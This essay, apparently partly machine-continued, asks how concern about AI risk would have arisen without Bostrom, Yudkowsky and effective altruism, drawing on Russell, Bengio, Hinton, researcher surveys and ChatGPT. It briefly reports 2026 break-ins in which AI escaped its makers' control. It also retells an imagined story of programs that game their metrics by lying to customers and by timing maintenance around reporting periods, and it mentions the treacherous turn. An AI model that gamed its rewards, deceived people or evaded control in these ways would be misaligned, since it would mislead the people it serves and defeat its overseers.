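Russell was asking what would happen if AI research succeeded before either FHI or MIRI existed. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" He later cited Yudkowsky and spoke at an FHI conference, but progress in AI also influenced him. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that almost all his contemporaries were seeing "examples of progress they just didn't expect". His example was a four-legged robot that kept its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over.

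Stuart Russell, co-author of a famous AI textbook, would still have been interested in AI risk without Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It is harder to say whether he would have campaigned on it or written *Human Compatible*, which Bengio read. If he wouldn't have, some of Bengio's concern comes indirectly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, through Russell, even though neither Hinton nor Bengio describes himself as a convert of any of the three groups.

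### How much ChatGPT changed

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knew the same technology and saw the same progress, but as Fortune notes, he doesn't think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. Impressive programs seem to worry mostly people who already think that a more capable machine would be hard to control.

Bengio guessed in 2023 that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He laughed as he said it, so the figures are only an impression. In a large survey of such researchers that year, which Obsolete also cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey the year before. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the 2023 survey was at least 5%.

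The survey that Katja Grace led several years earlier had also found a median of 5%. The wording of the questions may differ, but these results don't suggest that ChatGPT made the typical researcher think AI was much more dangerous. It made the danger seem closer, and it gave more researchers a reason to think about the subject when they weren't answering a survey. That would explain why Bengio saw so little attention to it in a field whose members gave such worrying answers.

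ChatGPT and its successors probably did much more than these groups to reach people who had never considered AI risk. A minister could try ChatGPT at home. The break-ins of summer 2026 then showed people real cases of AI getting out of its makers' control, which had an effect no book or conference could have had.

But we can't assume ChatGPT would have been released anyway. Some of OpenAI's founders had read Bostrom, and they started the company partly because they feared a dangerous monopoly. Without the three groups, different companies would have existed, and perhaps their products would have appeared at different times.

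### Imagining a quieter world

An essay from 2025 is aimed at people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for setting off the development of powerful AI, and who think that without them there would have been more time to make it safe. It describes an imagined world in which Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but years later and with little publicity. They sell them as useful office software, and nobody thinks of them as early steps towards general intelligence.

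Then small accidents begin. A telecoms company rewards its customer-service program for closing complaints quickly, and the program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises and its share price recovers. Suppliers respond to such cases by selling better monitoring, which they call "variance control" because nobody in this world talks about AI safety. In 2026 a program running warehouse robots learns to delay maintenance until just after each reporting period ends, which gives the company one excellent quarter and then a bad month.

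By 2027 the companies have noticed that much larger models work much better, and they catch up quickly. People recognise the danger around 2028, when programs already run much of the economy and it is probably too late. The story illustrates an argument from the dispute over the AI race, that a later start would make progress more abrupt.

The writer admits that a story isn't evidence, but also assumes much of what the story would need to show by stipulating that Hinton and Russell never worry. Hinton says a capable language model shocked him, so he might have been shocked in the quieter world too, once its models became equally capable. The accidents would also have given researchers practical examples of a machine doing what its makers measured instead of what they wanted.

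One reader replied that the world of 2025 would have looked much more like the real one, even without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone to replace them. Introductory philosophy courses already discussed thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue was already famous, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were forecasting when computers would match people. Yudkowsky helped founders meet investors, but others were looking for similar opportunities and would have found them a little later. The reader thought different people would have led different companies, and AI would have been perhaps six months to a year behind.

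The essay objects that this treats technology as bound to arrive on schedule. People were developing solar power in the 1970s, for example, but then neglected it for a couple of decades because it attracted little excitement or market pressure. Founders matter too, since companies that began with a concern for safety still behave very differently from companies that didn't. For AI, the point about founders is easier to defend than the one about neglect, because chips would have kept improving for other customers.

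The two disagree mainly about the speed of AI development, and they disagree less about awareness than they seem to. Even the reader who expected a similar world thought people would pay less attention to the possibility of doom and do less work on alignment. Both therefore credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with some of the concern about AI by 2025.

### Would awareness have come at all?

Without these groups, the world would probably still have taken AI risk seriously, at least in the broad sense that many people would have feared losing control of AI. When Dylan Matthews admitted in 2026 that he had been wrong about AI, a sceptical reader questioned whether the safety movement deserved credit for bringing the idea into the mainstream. The reader thought that films had already spread it decades earlier, and that the progress of language models might have led the Pope and the United Nations to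 make the same statements about AI without the movement.

The argument is partly plausible. The fear is decades older than any of the three groups, and international bodies usually comment on a technology that a billion people use. The claim that the statements would have been the same is weaker, because UN staff had consulted Toby Ord about existential risk before ChatGPT, so the UN's ideas about the risk did not come only from films. Without that advice, the UN would surely have spoken about AI, but it might have said little about extinction.

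A similar argument applies to effective altruists themselves. One of them wrote in 2025 that even if the movement had ignored AI for years and had never encountered Bostrom or LessWrong, anyone with large altruistic ambitions would by then have thought AI very important because it was growing so fast. This is likely, but it is a claim about 2025, not earlier years. The same writer thought the movement would have been much more confused if it had started paying attention to AI only after ChatGPT.

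### How much later would it have come?

ChatGPT appeared a little over eight years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If ChatGPT would have made everyone aware of the danger anyway, the book made the general public aware of it at most about eight years earlier. The true figure is probably much smaller, since most people ignored the subject until 2023. The early start mattered more for donors and researchers.

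Without FHI, the money would have come later. Karnofsky might have waited for some other sign that experts took the problem seriously, and Hawking and Russell's warning in the spring of 2014 shows that such a sign could have come without the book. The delay seems more likely to have lasted two or three years than until ChatGPT's release, though nobody can calculate it.

Without effective altruism, much of the argument would still have been published when it was, but fewer people would have had jobs working on AI risk. When Britain set up its taskforce in 2023, it could recruit people who had already spent years on the subject. Without such people, a government would have had to train its advisers while companies were releasing new models. Tallinn could have paid for some of the earlier work, but not at Open Philanthropy's scale.

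Yudkowsky's absence would have had the earliest effects. Without him, Tallinn might never have taken up AI risk or helped to found CSER and FLI. Other wealthy people might have taken Tallinn's place, as Musk partly did. But Musk's interest became public in 2014, about five years after Tallinn first wrote to Yudkowsky, and an organisation founded later would have had less time to win over researchers such as Russell.

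### What form would it have taken?

The groups probably made the most difference to what people feared. Bengio's record before 2023 is a good indication of how a conscientious AI researcher might have thought about danger without them. He recalled that he helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and later led an international working group on the subject. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, and he expected these measures to be enough. He had heard of existential risk by then but had set it aside. Hinton's fear in 2015 was also about how governments would use AI.

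So without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, people might well have worried about AI, but mainly about surveillance, unemployment and weapons. The same sceptic who mentioned the Pope noticed that the Australian government explained its plans for an AI safety institute mostly by talking about faked pornography and jobs, and took this as a sign that the institute would have been created anyway. It also shows that a government can easily take AI safety seriously while leaving out the possibility that AI escapes human control. Critics who think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms might prefer that outcome.

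Engineers would also have described their problems differently. The 2025 essay argued that people call a misbehaving model "misaligned" only because they learned to think of such systems as early versions of a general intelligence, and that otherwise they would have seen a high error rate and patched it. The patch might work equally well either way, but an engineer who thinks in error rates has no particular reason to ask whether a model is behaving well only during tests, the worry Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

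AI models may also have absorbed some of this, because they learn from human writing, which includes many essays about hostile machines. One commentator worried that these essays had taught models to expect conflict with their makers. But without them, models would still have learned from science fiction, which is not much more peaceful. Another commentator doubted that an AI able to wipe out humanity would be much influenced by what people had said about it.

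Some rationalists think Yudkowsky's most lasting effect was on how people in the field reason. One argued that AI safety would have become a cause without him but would have resembled many other movements, with clever and passionate people repeating whatever spread most easily, avoiding disagreement with their allies, and panicking too much to think carefully. Because the early writers tied the subject to the study of good reasoning, the field became better at noticing its own mistakes.

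Some evidence supports this. MIRI's director conceded much of Karnofsky's 2012 attack, which is unusual for a charity asking for money. But Karnofsky had learned at GiveWell how to criticise charities. Another participant in the discussion replied that GiveWell and the effective altruists had brought good habits of their own, which added to the rationalists'.

A third participant pointed out that members of any group tend to think it unusually reasonable, so their testimony about it should count for less. Some insiders had a less favorable view of their own group. One worried that Yudkowsky's personal following had more influence than his advice about reasoning. Another thought that the rationalists and effective altruists who work for AI companies or refuse to campaign for a pause were avoiding conflict with their allies.

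LessWrong and GiveWell may also have attracted mostly people who already reasoned carefully. Without the Sequences, such people would have reasoned roughly as well, but fewer of them would have been working on AI when ChatGPT came out.
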